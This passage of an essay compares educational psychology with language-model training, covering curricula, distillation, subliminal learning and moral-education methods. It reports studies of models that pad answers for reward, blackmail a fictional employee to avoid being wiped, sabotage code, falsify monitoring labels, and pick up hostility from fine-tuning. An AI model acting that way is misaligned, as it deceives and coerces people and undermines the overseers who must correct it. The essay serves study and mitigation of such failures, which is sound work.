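But the boy normally knows that there is more to history than the exam, and he wants the marks to achieve something else, such as a university place. The model that wrote "nothing" needed no such goal. Presumably, some of its early solutions contained a few unnecessary steps and scored higher, so training made such steps more probable. The boy is also saving himself work, while the model wrote much more than an honest solution requires.

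A teacher can tell the boy that he will regret padding his answers when he gets to university, and he may change his mind. A developer can put a similar warning in a model's prompt, but training will push the model back towards padded answers as long as they score higher, so the developer has to change the scoring. The comparison would fit better if a model worked out what the grader wanted and chose its answer accordingly, but repeated training steps cannot show that a model does this.

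### Rewards and interest

Rewards can also reduce a pupil's interest in something he already enjoys. In 1973 the psychologist Mark Lepper and his colleagues promised a certificate for drawing with felt-tip pens to some nursery-school children who already liked doing so. A week or two later, when nobody was offering certificates, these children spent about half as much of their free time drawing as children who had received no reward. Children who had received the certificate as a surprise did not lose interest. Edward Deci had found a similar effect in students he paid to solve puzzles.

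Psychologists disagree about how common this effect is. Deci and his colleagues distinguish controlling rewards, which learners see as attempts to steer them, from informational rewards, which show them that they are doing well. Controlling rewards reduce interest, while informational ones can increase it. Ho and colleagues roughly match this distinction to their own between reward as reinforcement and reward as communication. They also mention studies in which learners who thought the teacher already knew their ability found praise discouraging and took criticism well, perhaps because people praise easy successes only when they expect little.

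Reinforcement learning has something called intrinsic motivation too, but it is another reward. A designer might use

total reward = task reward + β × surprise

where surprise is the error in the program's prediction of what happens next, and β sets how much that counts. The program then explores places it can't yet predict. This can go wrong like any other added reward, since a program in a virtual maze may settle down in front of a television that shows random pictures. A large task reward can also outweigh the bonus, and the program then explores less. But when the task reward stops, the formula still pays for surprise at the same rate, whereas Lepper's children seemed to value drawing itself less than before.

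No one seems to have shown that a language model can lose interest the way the children did. One could test this with a model that often writes verse when a prompt lets it write anything. The developer would reward verse for a while, stop, and count the poems again. With the usual training methods, the model would probably write more verse than before, because reward makes verse more probable and stopping the reward doesn't by itself undo the change. Many developers also penalise a model for drifting from its earlier version, which might bring verse back to its original level if training continued. The rewarded children drew less than children who had never had a reward, but nothing in these procedures would obviously make a model write less verse than it did originally.

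## Help from a teacher

A reward shows a learner how well it did, but not what to do differently. Most teachers also ask leading questions, begin a solution and let the pupil finish it, or pick an example that makes a rule obvious. Vygotsky thought that what a child can do with such help reveals more about her than what she can do alone.

### Vygotsky's zone

Vygotsky (2017), in *The Problem of Teaching and Mental Development at School Age*, describes two children who both solve problems at the level of a seven-year-old. (The date is the translation's, since Vygotsky died in 1934.) When an examiner helps them with leading questions, examples and demonstrations, one child solves problems meant for nine-year-olds, while the other reaches only the level of seven and a half. The zone of proximal development is the difference between the level a child reaches with help and the level she reaches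 alone. It is two years for the first child and six months for the second, although both would get the same score on an ordinary test.

Vygotsky also predicted that a child will soon do alone what she can now do with help. In the 1978 collection *Mind in Society*, he supports this with a study by the American researcher Dorothea McCarthy, in which children could do alone at five to seven what they could do only under guidance or in groups at three to five. This is fairly weak support, because children get better at most things between those ages. A better test would compare these tasks with others that the younger children could not do even with help.

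Vygotsky concluded that good teaching comes before development and prompts it, whereas Piaget's followers would have a teacher wait for development. He didn't think all teaching has this effect. In his view, learning to write starts new mental development in a child, but learning to type only adds a skill. He also claimed that apes have no zone of proximal development, because by imitation they can solve only problems no harder than those they already solve alone. He therefore thought training could make them more skilled but not more intelligent.

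### Scaffolding

In 1976 David Wood, Jerome Bruner and Gail Ross described how a tutor helped young children build a pyramid from wooden blocks. They used the word "scaffolding" for a process that lets a novice achieve something "beyond his unassisted efforts". *Scaffolding Principles (by Bruner and his colleagues)* lists the tutor's six jobs: to interest the child in the task, simplify it, keep her working towards the goal, point out where her attempt differs from a correct one, limit her frustration, and demonstrate an idealised solution.

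Pea (2004), in *The Social and Technological Dimensions of Scaffolding and Related Theoretical Concepts*, argues that help is scaffolding only if the tutor also keeps checking what the learner can do and adjusts the help to match, and if the help fades. If a pupil always divides with a calculator, the calculator is part of how she divides, not a scaffold. Pea worries about pupils who produce expert-looking work because their software forces them to. He compares them to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to his owner's cues. Whether help was scaffolding therefore depends on what the learner can do after it is removed.

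Half of the tutor's jobs have no obvious counterpart in training a language model. Nobody has to interest the model, keep it at work or limit its frustration, because the training program decides what it practises and for how long. Simplifying the task, marking errors and demonstrating do have counterparts.

### Choosing tasks by success rate

The nearest thing to Vygotsky's zone comes from the kind of reinforcement learning that compares a group of attempts at one task, and so learns nothing when they all succeed or all fail. When each of G attempts succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of such a wasted group is

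pᴳ + (1 − p)ᴳ

With eight attempts, this gives:

| Success rate | Groups that teach nothing |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.8% |
| 90% (or 10%) | 43% |
| 99% (or 1%) | 92% |

Tasks that the model solves about half the time therefore waste the least computing, and developers now select them. *Learning to Reason at the Frontier of Learnability* (2025) scores each question by p(1 − p), where p is the model's success rate, so a question scores 0.25 at 50 per cent and 0.09 at 90 per cent. *Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (2025) keeps questions whose success rate falls in a middle band. *Placing Puzzle Pieces Where They Matter* (2026) uses a weak model to remove easy problems, then drops those that the model being trained never solves or already solves too often.

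*Goldilocks RL* (2026) points out a trap in predicting success rates. If a predictor cannot tell a trivial question from an impossible one, it may give both a 50 per cent chance, yet neither will ever produce a mixed group. The method therefore predicts how much the results will vary. *DARE* (2026) keeps the whole range of difficulty and draws tasks in proportion to

[p(1 − p)]^(κ/2)

where κ sets how strongly it prefers the middle. If κ is 2, a task with a 50 per cent success rate comes up 2.8 times as often as one with 90 per cent. The easy tasks stay in so that the model doesn't forget them, much as a teacher sets revision.

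These methods resemble teaching in the zone of proximal development, but they measure how often a model succeeds without help, while Vygotsky's zone depends on success with help. Suppose a model never solves either of two geometry problems on its own. When someone suggests drawing a line parallel to the base, it solves one of them half the time but still never solves the other. The problems differ as Vygotsky's two children did. A method that selects problems by success rate would discard both and choose one that the model solves half the time without any suggestion.

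Teachers and developers may both choose tasks of moderate difficulty, but their reasons also differ, so they share at most a method. The model learns nothing from a group of failed attempts because of how the program calculates each attempt's advantage. If the developer instead fine-tuned the model on a worked solution, its weights would change even for a problem it always fails. A child can also learn from a run of failures if somebody explains what went wrong.

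*Investigating the Zone of Proximal Development of Language Models for In-Context Learning* (2025) follows Vygotsky more closely. It defines a model's zone as the questions on which examples in the prompt improve its answers. This matches his definition, but it doesn't test his prediction that learners will soon do alone what they can now do with help. Examples in the prompt don't change the model's weights, so they won't improve its later answers once they are removed. To test the prediction, a developer could collect problems that a model always fails alone, half of which it can solve with a hint. The developer would then fine-tune the model on worked solutions to other problems of the same kinds and see whether it learns to solve that half first.

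### Hints that disappear

A model learns nothing from a task if all its attempts fail. A hint can help by making some attempts succeed, because the model learns from a mix of successes and failures. If the hint gives away so much that every attempt succeeds, the model again learns nothing.

In *AutoScaffold*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) had a second language model, the teacher, write hints for the student model. (This Zhang is different from the one who sorted web text by difficulty.) At regular intervals, the teacher reviews the student's attempts, works out why they fail, and adds advice to the student's training prompts, either for a whole class of tasks or for a single hard task. Before using new advice for a class of tasks, the teacher compares it with the old advice and with no advice on tasks set aside for testing. Early on, the teacher tended to write step-by-step procedures,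 and later it wrote corrections for particular mistakes.

The researchers then tested the students without any advice. These students succeeded at simulated household tasks 7.2 percentage points more often than students trained with ordinary reinforcement learning. The gain was 4.0 points on questions that require searching and up to 2.0 points on mathematics. The benefit therefore continued after the help ended, as Pea's definition requires.

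Adjusting the help also seems to matter. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the teacher's advice with a fixed set of published tips, the student did 8.1 points worse on the household tasks than with no advice at all. The tips also differed in content, so this doesn't show that the harm came only from their being fixed. Removing the teacher's checks on its own advice lowered the score by 14.1 points, about twice what the whole method had gained. Being able to solve a task evidently isn't enough to make a model good at helping a weaker one.

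Other methods control how much a hint reveals. *SCOPE-RL* (2026) breaks a problem into an ordered series of smaller ones, each with an answer a program can check, and rejects any series that gives away the final answer. *UCO* (2025) trains the teacher rather than the student. It defines five levels of hint, from an open question to a full solution of a similar problem, and tries all five on a student model. It then rewards the teacher for giving slightly less help than suits the student best. Because *UCO* measures the student's performance with help, it is closer to Vygotsky's theory than most methods that use his name.

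*Zone of Proximal Policy Optimization* (Lee, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a training method that gives a student model help with hard questions. Difficulty is measured only by the student's success rate, and a question counts as hard if fewer than half of the student's attempts succeed. For these questions, one new prompt shows the student a larger model's correct solution beside one of its own wrong ones, without labelling which is correct. Another lists the student's wrong answers and labels them all as wrong. The student still has to write its own solution, and training reinforces only the text the student wrote.

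The average score of the smallest student, which had 0.8 billion weights, rose from 41.0 to 50.3 on 16 tests with pictures. Ordinary reinforcement learning that kept returning to the hard questions without help reached 45.5, so about half of the improvement came from the help and the rest from practice.

### Curious robots and scripted tutors

Before language models, the researchers who took developmental psychology most seriously worked in developmental robotics, on machines that learn through a body. In 2007 Pierre-Yves Oudeyer and his colleagues put a robot dog on a baby's play mat with one toy it could bite and another it could hit. They rewarded it when its predictions improved. Without a timetable or a teacher, the robot went through a rough sequence of stages. It began by moving at random, then tried looking, biting and hitting in all directions, and eventually bit and hit the toys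 that responded.

A robot rewarded for surprise can keep watching random pictures on a television, because they stay unpredictable. Rewarding improvement avoids this problem, because the robot never gets better at predicting them. Selecting tasks by success rate has a similar weakness. A model asked to guess the result of a coin toss will always be right about half the time, so the formula p(1 − p), where p is the success rate, gives this useless task the highest score.

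Colas, Karch and colleagues (2022), in *Language and Culture Internalisation for Human-Like Autotelic AI*, call a system "autotelic" if it sets its own goals. They consider such systems Piagetian, since they learn by interacting with the physical world on their own, and object that the goals these systems invent mostly repeat what has already happened to them. They propose autotelic systems based on the ideas of Vygotsky, who thought that higher mental abilities appear first between people and then within the child, a process called internalisation. For example, a child counts aloud with an adult's help before she can count in her head. A Vygotskian system would likewise hear people describe, explain and advise, and learn to produce such remarks for itself.

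The paper by Colas and colleagues is a proposal and a review, so its evidence comes from existing systems. A program that has learned to grasp blue objects and to put green ones on a table can often grasp green objects without further training. Another can generate different scenes that fit a description and choose one to aim for. In IMAGINE, which Colas and others built in 2020, a scripted partner describes what the program has just done, and the program recombines the words into goals that nobody has mentioned. These results show that language can widen the range of a learner's goals, which is part of what Colas and colleagues want. But recombining phrases is a much smaller achievement than turning a tutor's guidance into one's own way of thinking.

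In *The SocialAI School*, Kovač, Portelas and colleagues (2023) focus on the abilities a child needs before anyone can teach her much. They take joint attention, pointing, imitation and swapping roles with a partner from the American psychologist Michael Tomasello, and scaffolding and "formats" from Bruner. Formats are routines, such as peekaboo, in which a baby learns what to expect from the other person. The researchers built a simple grid world where a program has to deal with a scripted character, for example by working out what the character is pointing at.

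Kovač and colleagues test whether a learner can use pointing in a new situation, whether learning one role in a joint task helps with the other, and whether a scaffolded environment speeds up learning. They present these experiments as examples of what the tool can be used to study, and do not claim to have built a socially competent machine. A scripted character is also an easy partner, because it cannot misunderstand the learner or change its mind about what to teach.

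### Why the teacher chose this example

A pupil can learn from a teacher's choice of example. Suppose a visitor is learning a word that means either "poodle" or "dog", and her host points to a poodle, although there is also a labrador in the garden. If he had wanted to teach "dog", pointing to the labrador would have been better because it would have ruled out "poodle". So the word probably means "poodle".

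Patrick Shafto, Noah Goodman and Thomas Griffiths (2014) expressed this reasoning in two formulas:

P(teacher shows example | rule) ∝ P(learner infers rule | example)

P(learner infers rule | example) ∝ P(teacher shows example | rule) × P(rule)

The teacher prefers examples that lead the learner to the right rule, and the learner assumes that the teacher has done so. The formulas for the teacher's choice and the learner's inference depend on each other, so one can start with a guess and apply them in turn. Suppose a host points to one of two dogs, only one of which is a poodle, to teach a visitor a word that is equally likely to mean "poodle" or "dog". If the host chose at random between the dogs that fit the word, he would be twice as likely to show the poodle when he meant "poodle" as when he meant "dog", so a visitor shown the poodle would give "poodle" a probability of 2/3. A host who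 expects this will show the poodle only a quarter of the time when he means "dog". A visitor who expects the host to do that arrives at 4/5, then 6/7 in the next round, and the probability keeps rising towards 1.

People do something like this. In one experiment, participants who taught the position of a hidden rectangle by marking points inside it tended to mark opposite corners. Learners who knew that a teacher had chosen the points drew tighter rectangles around them. Children may infer too much from what a teacher shows them. Elizabeth Bonawitz and her colleagues (2011) gave preschoolers a toy with several hidden functions. The children explored less if a teacher had shown them one function than if they had seen an adult discover it by accident, presumably because they thought the teacher would have shown them any others.

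Ordinary training doesn't allow for this inference. A change to the weights depends on the example and the prediction error, so it is the same whether a teacher chose the example or a program drew it at random. In-context learning might be different, because a prompt can mention the teacher and models have been trained on many descriptions of lessons. A researcher could show a model the poodle in two prompts, telling it in one that a teacher chose the example and in the other that it was drawn at random. If the model were more confident of "poodle" when told that a teacher chose the example, it would be responding to the choice as people do. That alone would not show that it reasons about the teacher, since it might have learned from human writing that teachers' examples tend to be narrow.

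### Learning from another model's answers

The commonest kind of teacher for a language model is another language model. In distillation, developers train the student on the teacher's outputs. Sometimes these are just the teacher's written answers, but the student can also learn from the probabilities behind them by minimising

−Σ q(t) log p(t)

where q(t) is the probability the teacher gives to each possible next token t, and p(t) the student's. After "The capital of Australia is", the teacher might give "Canberra" 90 per cent and "Sydney" 8 per cent. The student learns the answer, and also that Sydney is a much likelier mistake than Lima. No human teacher can tell a pupil how likely she was to say every other word in the language.

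Lee and colleagues compared distillation with their method of putting the teacher's solutions in the prompt. On the picture tests, distillation raised the smallest student's average by about 0.9 points, while help in the prompt raised it by 9.3. On text and video tests, which were further from the training material, distillation lowered the scores by 2.5 points, while help in the prompt raised them by 6.8. For a student with 9 billion weights, distillation lowered the scores by only 0.3 points. Lee and colleagues suggest that a small network can't match a large one's probabilities and keep its other abilities. The difference between the methods resembles that between a pupil copying an answer and using it to solve the problem. Distillation can still be useful, and DeepSeek used it to combine its expert models into one.

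### Traits that travel through numbers

In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Alex Cloud and colleagues found that a student can also pick up things that are not in the lesson. They told a language model that it loved owls and had it continue lists of numbers. After removing anything that wasn't a number, they fine-tuned a second copy of the original model, the student, on the lists. When asked for its favourite animal, the original model had named the owl 12 per cent of the time, while the student named it more than 60 per cent of the time. Other students acquired hostile attitudes from a teacher's numbers, even though the researchers had removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666.

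The effect generally disappeared when teacher and student came from different base models. It also disappeared when the researchers put the numbers in the student's prompt instead of training the student on them. This suggests that the numbers contain no hidden message about owls that any reader could learn to decode.

A model with two weights shows how this can happen. Its liking for owls equals the first weight, and its output on a number task equals the sum of both. Teacher and student start with both weights at zero. Raising the teacher's first weight to 1 makes it like owls and also raises its output on the number task to 1. The student then trains on the number task until its output is 1 as well. Training changes both of the student's weights equally, so each becomes 0.5, and the student now has half of the teacher's liking for owls. If the student's liking for owls were stored in a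 third weight that didn't affect the number task, the same training would leave that liking at zero.

Cloud and colleagues proved a more general version. If the teacher and student start out identical and the teacher takes one small training step, then a small step by the student towards the teacher's outputs, on any material, cannot move the student away from what the teacher learned. Real fine-tuning takes many steps, so the proof helps explain the result but doesn't guarantee it. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) reports that the student inherits the trait only sometimes, although the effect has appeared in models from OpenAI, Alibaba and Google. It attributes the effect to LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the rest unchanged. If so, the effect in language models may be narrower than it first seemed. But Cloud and colleagues also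 found it in a small network for recognising handwritten digits, which they trained without LoRA. The student learned to recognise digits from the teacher's irrelevant outputs on random noise.

No human theory of teaching predicts this. A behaviourist would look for a reward connected with owls, and Vygotsky would look for a conversation about them. A pupil who tried to work out why the teacher had chosen these numbers would never think of owls. Children do pick up attitudes that their teachers never state, but they get them from cues such as a tone of voice or a raised eyebrow, which another child in the room could also notice. Here, a student whose starting weights differ from the teacher's usually learns nothing about the trait from the same lessons. Human pupils never begin as copies of their teachers, so educational theorists had no reason to consider this case.

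Developers often begin with copies of the same model. DeepSeek's expert models came from the same base, and unwanted traits are most likely to pass along with the skills when teacher and student share a base. A school inspector can read a textbook to see what it teaches, but a developer who reads every line of a teacher model's output may still miss something the student will learn from it. Using a teacher from a different model family should help, as should testing the student after training for the teacher's known faults.

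## Moral education by practice, by reasons and from the start

A model can pick up hostility from lists of numbers without anyone meaning to teach it. Parents and teachers who want to form a child's character on purpose usually have the child practise good conduct, explain the reasons for it, and start early. Developers have tried versions of all three methods on language models.

### Practice

In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle compares becoming just with learning the lyre. People become good or bad players by playing, so it matters how they practise. He then asks how a boy can become just by doing just acts, since doing them seems to require being just already. Aristotle answers that a boy can write a correct sentence before he knows any grammar, by luck or because somebody tells him what to write. In the same way, he can share his food because his father tells him to. To be just, he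 must do such acts knowingly, choose them for their own sake, and act from a settled character.

Knowledge matters for bad acts too. Aristotle mentions someone who gives a man a drink to save his life, not knowing that it will kill him. Aristotle doesn't count this as a voluntary killing, and presumably he wouldn't count it as practice in murder either.

Several papers apply this account to machines. *The Virtuous Machine* (2018) argues that a machine whose task is to act virtuously might learn virtue, because machine learning improves performance through experience, much as Aristotle's learner improves in virtue. *Virtue Ethics For Ethically Tunable Robotic Assistants* (2024) objects that habituation is only part of the theory, since a virtuous agent must also decide deliberately and act for the right reason. In *Designing a Future Worth Wanting* (2022), by contrast, moral habituation itself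 includes learning why an act is good, and the learner gradually comes to enjoy doing it.

### When bad practice spreads

In 2025 Jan Betley and his colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 conversations in which a user asks for help with a program and receives code with a security hole, without being warned about it. The model had practised only this narrow kind of bad conduct, but it then behaved badly in conversations unrelated to code. On a selected set of questions, it gave hostile or harmful answers about 20 per cent of the time, such as saying that AI should rule over people, while the original model never did. Betley and his colleagues called this emergent misalignment, where "misaligned" means roughly that a system acts against the values its developers intended.

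They also ran two controls. Fine-tuning on secure code did not have this effect. In the other control, the model wrote the same insecure code, but the user explained that he needed it for a computer security class, and the misalignment almost disappeared. The code itself therefore cannot explain why the first model changed so much.

According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), the effect has since appeared across model families, sizes and fine-tuning methods, but researchers still disagree about its cause. The kind of bad behaviour also depends on what the model practises. Models trained on insecure code tend to seek control and violate privacy, while models trained on bad advice tend to recommend harmful things.

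The effects of good practice can spread as well. *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (2026) describes a model trained only to be helpful, which researchers then fine-tuned on examples of good conduct. They had removed a whole category of safety problems from the examples, but the model became safer in that category too. This is roughly what Aristotle would expect of a pupil who practises one kind of good act and begins to acquire a character.

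### Asking for the bad act

The security class suggests a way to limit the damage from bad examples. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) began each training conversation with an instruction that asked for the unwanted behaviour, then removed the instruction after training. (This is a different Tan from the one who compared models with children.) In their simplest experiment, they trained GPT-4.1 on correct answers to mathematics questions, all written in Spanish and in capital letters. Ordinarily a model learns both habits. When each training conversation began with "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered new questions in English, often still in capitals.

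They then tried this on emergent misalignment, with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant". The models still learned to write insecure code, but they gave far fewer misaligned answers to other questions. Instructions that accurately describe the bad behaviour also work, such as a statement that the model's code often contains a subtle error. A similarly worded placebo statement that users often ask for code had no such effect.

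Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the training examples less surprising, so training has less reason to change the model in general. A toy model with two weights shows how this could work. Let the chance of a Spanish answer be

P(Spanish) = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + wx))

where x is 1 if the instruction is present and 0 if it is not. At first b is −4.6 and w is 7.6, so the model answers in Spanish 1 per cent of the time without the instruction and 95 per cent of the time with it. Suppose a developer trains it on Spanish answers until it gives them 99 per cent of the time. Without the instruction, b has to rise from −4.6 to 4.6. With the instruction, b + w has to rise only from 3 to 4.6. The two weights share this rise equally, so b ends at −3.8. When the developer removes the instruction, the model speaks Spanish only about 2 per cent of the time.

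A weaker instruction protects less. If the instruction at first produces Spanish only half the time, b ends at −2.3, and the model later speaks Spanish 9 per cent of the time without the instruction. A second paper with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), found in real models that the more strongly an instruction brought out the bad behaviour before training, the less of it remained afterwards. According to a summary of one of that paper's results by Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, a model trained on examples of cheating on programming tests, with prompts that asked it to cheat, did not learn to cheat.

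### Whether the learner's view matters

Aristotle thought a learner's view of an act matters because it determines what he is choosing. A student who writes insecure code for a security class is doing something different from a programmer who hides a security hole in a customer's software. In the toy model, the instruction matters only because it makes the answer easier to predict. Both accounts explain why the same code has different effects in different conversations. They also explain the placebo result, because the placebo neither changes what the act is nor makes bad code more likely.

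Some of the other results are hard to explain on Aristotle's account. Tan and colleagues also fine-tuned a model on harmless but unpopular tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. Although these tastes are not vices, the model became more misaligned, while a model trained on popular tastes did not. The researchers suggest that the model "perceives" ill will in the examples, which the instruction about malice explains away. Perhaps it has learned from human writing that people who give perverse answers to one question tend to give them to others.

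The instruction is also strange as moral education. If a mother told her son he was wicked every time he was about to lie, most people would expect him to become wicked. Giving the model such an instruction seems to keep the lie from affecting its character. A closer human comparison is a boy who plays a liar on stage, because he knows that the lies belong to the part. But he understands what a play is before rehearsals begin, and the model's protection may be only a learned link between the instruction and the behaviour. In another experiment, Tan and colleagues first taught a model that someone called Bob speaks Spanish. "You are Bob" then gave almost as much protection as an instruction to speak Spanish. A similar link between Alice and capital letters gave much weaker protection.

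The protection is also incomplete. Models trained with these instructions still gave a misaligned answer very occasionally, and some later prompts about writing code could bring the misalignment back. This suggests that the models lacked the settled character Aristotle wanted.

The evidence therefore supports a shared pattern, since narrow practice can change conduct widely in both humans and artificial minds, and the effect depends on the setting. Practice in good conduct is also partly a shared method. There is little evidence of a shared mechanism, because a difference in prediction error could explain much of what the experiments found.

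### Reasons

The American psychologist Martin Hoffman studied what parents do when a child has hurt somebody. Some assert power, by smacking the child or taking away a toy. Others explain how the act affected the other person ("You pushed him, and now he's crying"), which Hoffman called induction. In a 1967 study of twelve-year-olds by Hoffman and Herbert Saltzstein, children whose mothers often used induction tended to show more signs of a conscience, such as guilt after doing wrong, and those whose mothers relied on power tended to show fewer. The fathers' methods had no clear connection with the children's morals.

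Such studies cannot easily show that the explanations were responsible. Parents may explain more to a gentle child because explanations work on her, and resort to threats with an aggressive one. Hoffman did propose a mechanism, in which a threat makes the child think about what will happen to himself, while an explanation makes him think about the child he pushed. He feels some of the other child's distress and then guilt at having caused it. Later he remembers the lesson but not who taught it, so it seems to be his own idea.

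Anthropic also favours explanation. Its *Claude's Constitution*, written mainly by Amanda Askell, describes at length the character the company wants its models to have. The document contains a few absolute prohibitions, for example on serious help with biological weapons. Otherwise Anthropic prefers judgement to rules and tries to give reasons for the rules it includes. It grants that rules are more predictable and make violations easier to spot, but argues that unexplained rules generalise badly. For example, if a developer trained Claude to recommend professional help in every emotional conversation, even when this would do the user no good, Claude might learn that it is the sort of entity that protects itself before it helps anybody. Emergent misalignment raises the same worry, but here the rule sounds responsible.

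### Teaching Claude why

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic tried to fix a specific fault in Claude. In one test, Claude works as an email assistant for a fictional organisation and learns that an employee called Kyle is about to wipe it and that he is having an affair. Claude Sonnet 4 and other models from 2025 sometimes threatened to reveal the affair unless he called off the wipe.

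The researchers first fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 similar situations in which an AI has a chance to do wrong and doesn't take it. This lowered the misalignment rate only from 22 to 15 per cent. They then generated new answers with extra instructions, such as to be deeply honest or to respect human decisions, and removed the instructions before training. In the new answers, the AI still behaved well, but it more often explained its values and why it was refusing. Training on the best set of these answers lowered the rate to about 3 per cent. These figures are averages over tests of blackmail, sabotaging research and framing somebody for a crime, though some accounts describe them as rates of blackmail alone.

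With about 85 million tokens of such examples, the rate fell to roughly 1 per cent. The researchers got the same result from just 3 million tokens of conversations in which a user faces a dilemma, such as whether to break a rule to reach a reasonable goal, and asks Claude for advice. Claude never has to resist temptation itself in these conversations. After this training, it behaved better when its own survival was at stake, and it did better than the other experimental models on a broader test of conduct.

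Aristotle complained about people who take refuge in talking about virtue instead of practicing it, like patients who listen carefully to the doctor and then do nothing he prescribes. But a language model's advice and actions are both text, so the gap between them is smaller than it is for a patient. A person who gives excellent advice about honesty may still lie out of fear, and nothing shows that the model has to overcome a similar fear.

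It is less certain that the reasons made the difference, because the extra instructions may have improved the answers in other ways too. For the advice conversations, Claude rewrote each answer to fit the relevant part of the constitution. Without this step, the misalignment rate was 19 per cent, so advising a user about ethics was not enough by itself. The rewriting may have supplied better reasons, better advice or both. The amount of training is a less likely explanation, because the researchers repeated some comparisons with 8,000 examples in each set and got similar results.

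Reasons could help a model in at least two ways unrelated to Hoffman's. First, a single refusal to blackmail Kyle fits many rules, including "never mention affairs" and "never write to Kyle", and an explanation identifies the intended one. Second, training on explanations may lead the model to write one before it acts, and what it writes next then depends on that explanation. A developer could test the second possibility by making the trained model choose an action before it writes anything else.

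### The same examples with different reasons

Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, ran an experiment that separates the effect of reasons from that of examples. (This Li is not the one who sorted models' abilities by Piaget's stages.) They added a stage between pre-training and fine-tuning, in which a model trains on many synthetic documents about the values its developers want it to have. One version of Meta's Llama 3.1-8B trained on documents stating that it should prefer certain cheeses because they are affordable, and another on documents stating that it should prefer the same cheeses because they are American. Both versions then trained on identical conversations, in which an assistant says, for instance, that it prefers cream cheese to Brie.

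The first model went on to prefer cheaper options in art, transport and fashion. The second took more pro-American positions on politics and culture. Since the conversations about cheese were the same, the documents must have caused the difference. Cheese also suits such a test because models have no strong views on it. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), which also uses cheese preferences, points out that models already partly follow rules such as "Be Honest" before any special training, which makes its effect harder to see.

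Li and colleagues then tried the method on tests like the one with Kyle, using two models from Alibaba. The documents explained how a fear of being shut down can distort judgement, and drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. The table gives the average misalignment rates.

| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 68% | 54% |
| Examples with written-out reasoning | 48% | 14% |
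| Documents about values, then examples | 5% | 7% |

Neither the documents nor the examples alone came close to this result. That seems to favour Aristotle's view that a learner needs both practice and an understanding of what he is doing. But the documents may help less as practice increases. With up to 80,000 examples that included written-out reasoning, Qwen3-32B did about as well without the documents as with them, although both versions scored so close to zero by then that any difference would have been hard to detect.

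The researchers also compared three sets of documents built around the same five rules. One only stated the rules, another explained the values behind them, and a third, as long as the second, divided them into many subrules. Both additions made the models behave better, so some of the benefit of an explanation may come from saying more about what the rule covers. But explanations did more to stop models from twisting a rule to excuse a harmful act. Qwen2.5-32B did this 20 per cent of the time with bare rules, 12 per cent with subrules and 2 per cent with explanations. For Qwen3-32B, the figures were 6, 2 and 0 per cent.

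These findings are fairly good evidence for a shared method, because giving reasons improves the conduct of both children and models, at least on these tests. The mechanism is probably different. The explanations Hoffman describes work by making a child feel for the victim, while the model that preferred American cheese didn't need empathy. The method also works with bad or arbitrary reasons, so developers still have to choose the reasons well.

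Anthropic ran the Claude experiments on its own models, using tests it had mostly designed and training examples that Claude wrote. Outsiders cannot retrain Claude Sonnet 4 to check the results. The experiments with Llama and Qwen are easier to repeat because anyone can download those models and the researchers published their code. Kutasov and colleagues say they cannot rule out harmful conduct in situations their tests miss. In July 2026, Anthropic published case studies in which leading models from several developers sabotaged code, helped with fraud and falsified labels meant for monitoring AI.

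### Raising a model from its first word

The explanations in these experiments came after pre-training, when the model had already been trained on most of its data. Aristotle thought the habits people form from childhood make all the difference. Aydin, Cyron and colleagues (2025), in *From Model Training to Model Raising*, similarly want a model to learn values from the first token. They compare the current practice of adding values after abilities to putting lipstick on a pig.

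They would rewrite the training text in five ways. It would have a single narrator, so the model would read about an "I" reading *Moby Dick* rather than the bare text of the book. The narrator would learn facts through experiences, such as a kind grandfather teaching him or her about forestry and caring for the woods. The narrator would also talk with teachers, friends and relatives. Lessons would go from simple to complex, with definitions of honesty before dilemmas in journalism. The values would be present throughout, in the hope that nobody could later remove them without also damaging the model's knowledge.

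Aydin and colleagues present no experiments and call their proposal food for thought. The grandfather would be a character in a text that the model learns to predict, so the detached lever argument applies to his kindness. They also acknowledge that a model with firm values might be harder to adapt to different products. The corpus is too large for people to rewrite, so existing language models would have to do it. A new model with its own random starting weights probably wouldn't inherit hidden traits through lists of numbers, but it could still learn any prejudice that the rewriting models put into the stories.

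Drechsler and Plump (2026), in *Formal Raising*, worry that nobody could check which values such a model had absorbed. They would write some values down as properties that a program can test. Each property has a priority, and a few are absolute. To compare two actions, the program counts the properties each one violates at every priority level. It ranks the actions by the highest level at which the counts differ, putting the one with fewer violations there first.

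Suppose an armed man asks where his neighbour is hiding. Telling him the truth would endanger a life, and protecting life has priority 100, while lying would violate truthfulness, which has priority 50. The program therefore ranks the lie above the truth, although it has no rule that permits lying. If silence would violate neither property, the program ranks it above both. If two actions violate the same properties, the program reports that it cannot decide between them. Drechsler and Plump suggest that a teacher could turn such cases into new lessons.

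They have written a small program that makes these comparisons, but they have not trained a model with it. Someone also has to enter into the program the fact that a life is in danger. A child who knows that life matters more than truth still has to notice the gun, and much of moral education is learning to notice such things. So neither proposal is yet evidence that a human theory of upbringing applies to machines.

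### Whether early values last

Other researchers have put values into pre-training and measured the result. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (*Alignment Pretraining*, 2026) trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on about 550 billion tokens, varying only the text about AI. They trained one model on ordinary text, which includes many stories about dangerous machines, and another on text from which a filter had removed most discussion of AI. They trained two more on ordinary text plus about 1 per cent synthetic documents, which showed AI systems behaving well or badly when a lot was at stake.

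The researchers then gave each model thousands of situations with two possible actions and asked which action an AI assistant would take. In one situation, the assistant is designing its successor and can secretly make the successor loyal to the assistant's own values.

| What the model read about AI | Misaligned choices, main questions | Misaligned choices, questions no document was written for |
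|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Added stories of bad conduct | 51% | 40% |
| Added stories of good conduct | 9% | 6% |

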